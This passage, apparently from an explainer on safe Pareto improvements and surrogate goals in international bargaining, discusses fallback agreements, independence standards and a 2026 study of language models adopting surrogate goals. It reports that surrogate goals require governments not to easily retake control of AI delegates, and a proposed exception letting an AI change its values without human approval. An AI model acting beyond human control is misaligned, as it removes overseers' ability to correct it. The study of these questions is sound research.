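The main objection to these schemes is that states will take more risks once a clash does less damage. When A and B can each commit to 85, each does so 30% of the time and has an expected payoff of 59.5. Suppose the states agree that after a clash each will receive a fallback worth 20 instead of 0, perhaps a small emergency quota. Clashes happen 9% of the time, so if neither state changes its behaviour, each one's expected payoff rises by 1.8 to 61.3.

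But a state that knows about the fallback has less to fear from committing. Committing is now worth 85(1 − p) + 20p if the rival commits with probability p, and waiting is worth 70(1 − p) + 35p as before. These are equal when p is 0.5. Each state then commits half the time, clashes happen 25% of the time, and each state expects 52.5 points, so the fallback leaves each of them 7 points worse off.

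| Fallback after a clash | Each expects, if behaviour stays the same | Each commits, if both anticipate the fallback | Each then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5 | 30% | 59.5 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 37.5% | 56.9 |
| 20 | 61.3 | 50% | 52.5 |
| 35 | 62.7 | 100% | 35 |

Replacing war with a peaceful breakdown can leave states worse off. In the version of the game where a clash means war, this change lowers the payoff of perfectly calculating states from 66.5 to 59.5. It raises the payoff from 50.5 to 59.5 for states that commit 30% of the time whether or not a clash means war. A peaceful fallback therefore helps most when clashes come from misjudgement, and may do harm when they come from calculated gambles.

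A fallback is a safe Pareto improvement only if the states keep making the same demands. That is why Aliceland's commissioners lose pay after a harmless clash, and why the token game scales every payoff. Both arrangements lead whoever sets the demand to act as if a clash were as bad as before. But the government choosing the delegate still knows that a clash would now do less harm. It might pick a bolder delegate or gradually come to favour software that demands more, perhaps without anyone deciding on a tougher policy.

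The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It describes two possible standards for this. Under participation independence, a state demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would not join.

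Suppose A expects B to sign the fallback worth 20 and therefore plans to commit half the time. If A would stick to this plan even after B refused to sign, A satisfies participation independence. B then has no reason to refuse, because it can expect 52.5 either way. Yet each state would have expected 59.5 if nobody had thought of the fallback. Foreknowledge independence prevents this loss by requiring A to commit only 30% of the time, as it would have if it had never counted on B's signature. If both states meet this standard, each expects 61.3.

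The Center argues for participation independence on the simple ground that a party loses nothing by joining. It is unsure whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, but going by the numbers here, states should probably care about it a great deal. Foreknowledge independence is much harder to check than participation independence, because it depends on what a government would have done if it had expected something different.

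### Choosing among rival improvements

Several safe improvements are often available, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a second kind of unarmed claim. If both commissions make it, Aliceland peacefully takes the whole desert. Bobbesia would still prefer this to war, but it likes the original scheme better, so the two countries could end up in conflict over which scheme to use.

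Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can gain without winning this argument, by accepting whichever improvement the other side proposes, as long as no safe change would improve the proposal further. Bobbesia avoids the war whichever improvement it accepts. This is good advice if the commissions' choices are already fixed. But if A knows that B will accept any fallback, A can propose one that gives A everything after a clash, and then commit every time.

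DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists a set of acceptable replacements instead of just one, and a shared rule picks from those on both lists. They prove that, under certain beliefs, each side will always be willing to list enough replacements to guarantee both sides at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the game where both sides demand 85, this guarantees each side at least 35, the payoff from giving in.

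This would prevent the worst disasters without any agreement on fairness. But if A and B both expected to receive 35 after a clash, as in the last row of the table above, they would always commit and always end up with 35. If they could also demand 100, giving in to that demand would be worth 0, so the guarantee would improve only on outcomes worse than 0, such as war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, within each type of scheme, allowing payments tends to make the choice harder. The parties can then haggle over how to share the improvement. Changing the delegates' goals, as Aliceland and Bobbesia do, tends to leave less to argue about than token games do. A state may therefore have to choose between a scheme that is easier to verify and one that is easier to agree on.

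### What each side has to believe

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each side will prefer to add renegotiation to its program if it is certain that the other won't punish it for this. One reason to believe the other won't is that A can offer the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it, so any that did would lose it. But B might not look closely enough to notice this condition. It might see only that A uses some scheme of this kind and bargain harder with every state that does. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the objections it still has to examine. It also says that one of the published algorithms needs repair because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

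The same theory assumes that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which is far harder than checking which program is running. The Center suggests that a surrogate goal might need less verification, because A could check that B had changed its delegate's goal and handed over the whole negotiation. Token games need even less, since the states only have to see whether the promised outcome follows the announced moves. The theory also assumes that both sides choose their programs independently, but one state will often choose first. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, but the researchers haven't finished checking.

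Oesterheld also points out that proving a new set of instructions is better than the usual one doesn't prove it is the best available. Unarmed claims are better for Aliceland than simply trusting its commission, but Aliceland might do even better by ordering the commission to claim the desert whatever happens.

One reply is to find an improvement that works with any strategy, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. Aliceland could then order its commission to claim the desert whatever happens, and to accept the replacement for war if Bobbesia makes the same claim. Another is to adopt the improvement first and consider other commitments separately afterwards. Both replies work only if Bobbesia doesn't change its demands in response.

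### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive directory listing. The company threatens to pay for damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often in both cases.

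The researchers compared four methods:

- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step method used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without knowing about the surrogate goal.
- A variant of this method used a model with extra training for the translation step.
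- The last method trained a model directly to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones.

Direct training matched the responses best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers measured these with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so a surrogate goal shouldn't change a delegate's behaviour. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the directly trained models. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5% when the model could reason first and by more than 10% when it couldn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on ordinary tests of ability, mainly because the model refused more questions.

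The models are now very old. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and they also tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers had to write elaborate prompts to get a useful mixture of responses. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method.

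The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can produce the right responses when the only choice is whether to give in. A government would usually have more options. Faced with sanctions, it might look for other suppliers, an option with no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money. Sanctions may also hurt a third country, which burning money would not. Nobody played the threatener, so the results don't show whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and direct threats at it.

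### What a state would have to do

To protect itself from A's sanctions with a surrogate goal, B would have to give its delegate the goal, prove this to A, and let the delegate make real concessions to stop A from burning A's own money. Most parliaments would find that hard to explain to voters. B's ministers would also be tempted to overrule the delegate, since they know they lose nothing by refusing. A can foresee this and will go back to threatening sanctions. A surrogate goal therefore works only if the government can't easily take back control, which conflicts with the principle that people should always be able to stop an AI system.

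A token game or an agreed fallback requires less of the technology. Two governments could write one into an ordinary treaty, appoint a neutral body to run any lottery, and let a tribunal decide whether each side had kept its promises. They would still have to choose their demands as if a clash would be as damaging as before. A fallback that nobody expected would best meet this condition, but it would be unexpected only the first time.

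The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two possible precedents, single combat and counting coup, but warns of "important disanalogies". In single combat, two champions fight in place of their armies. Among the peoples of the North American Plains, a warrior could count coup by touching an enemy and getting away, which won him honour without his having to kill anyone. Both resemble a safe improvement because they replace a deadly contest with a less deadly one.

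Neither is a close match. A stronger army that agrees to a duel may lose because the weaker army has the better fighter. Counting coup was a way to earn prestige, and warriors still killed one another. The old stories about champions also suggest that losers don't always accept the result. In the Bible, the Philistines promise to serve Israel if Goliath loses, but they run away when he does. In the *Iliad*, a duel between Paris and Menelaus is supposed to end the Trojan War, but a goddess carries Paris off and the fighting resumes. These are legends rather than evidence, but they raise the same problem as the lottery, which is that the losing side still has an army.

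### Commitments that rule these agreements out

A hasty commitment can make a safe improvement impossible even if both sides would later want one. Suppose A's parliament orders its delegate to demand 85 and impose sanctions automatically if B refuses, with no exceptions. If B then proposes a harmless substitute for the sanctions, A's delegate can't accept it. A could have avoided this with a clause letting the delegate accept a substitute that left neither side worse off, if B accepted it too. The clause doesn't lower A's demand, so B can't exploit it as it could exploit a promise to withdraw. But it makes a clash less damaging, so A should still choose its demand as if the clause didn't exist.

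Safety rules can have the same effect by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war had wiped out the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no humans are left to give approval.

States may also have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. If a state sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, the people setting them have little reason for restraint, whereas people who set demands after the goal is adopted have something to lose from the threats those demands provoke.

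The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without special help, but it isn't certain enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without looking for safer alternatives, and whether giving them material on the subject helps. So far it has found them mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background. It also warns that attempts to fix this could make models too slow to commit. A delegate trained to put off all commitments would delay signing a fallback agreement too.
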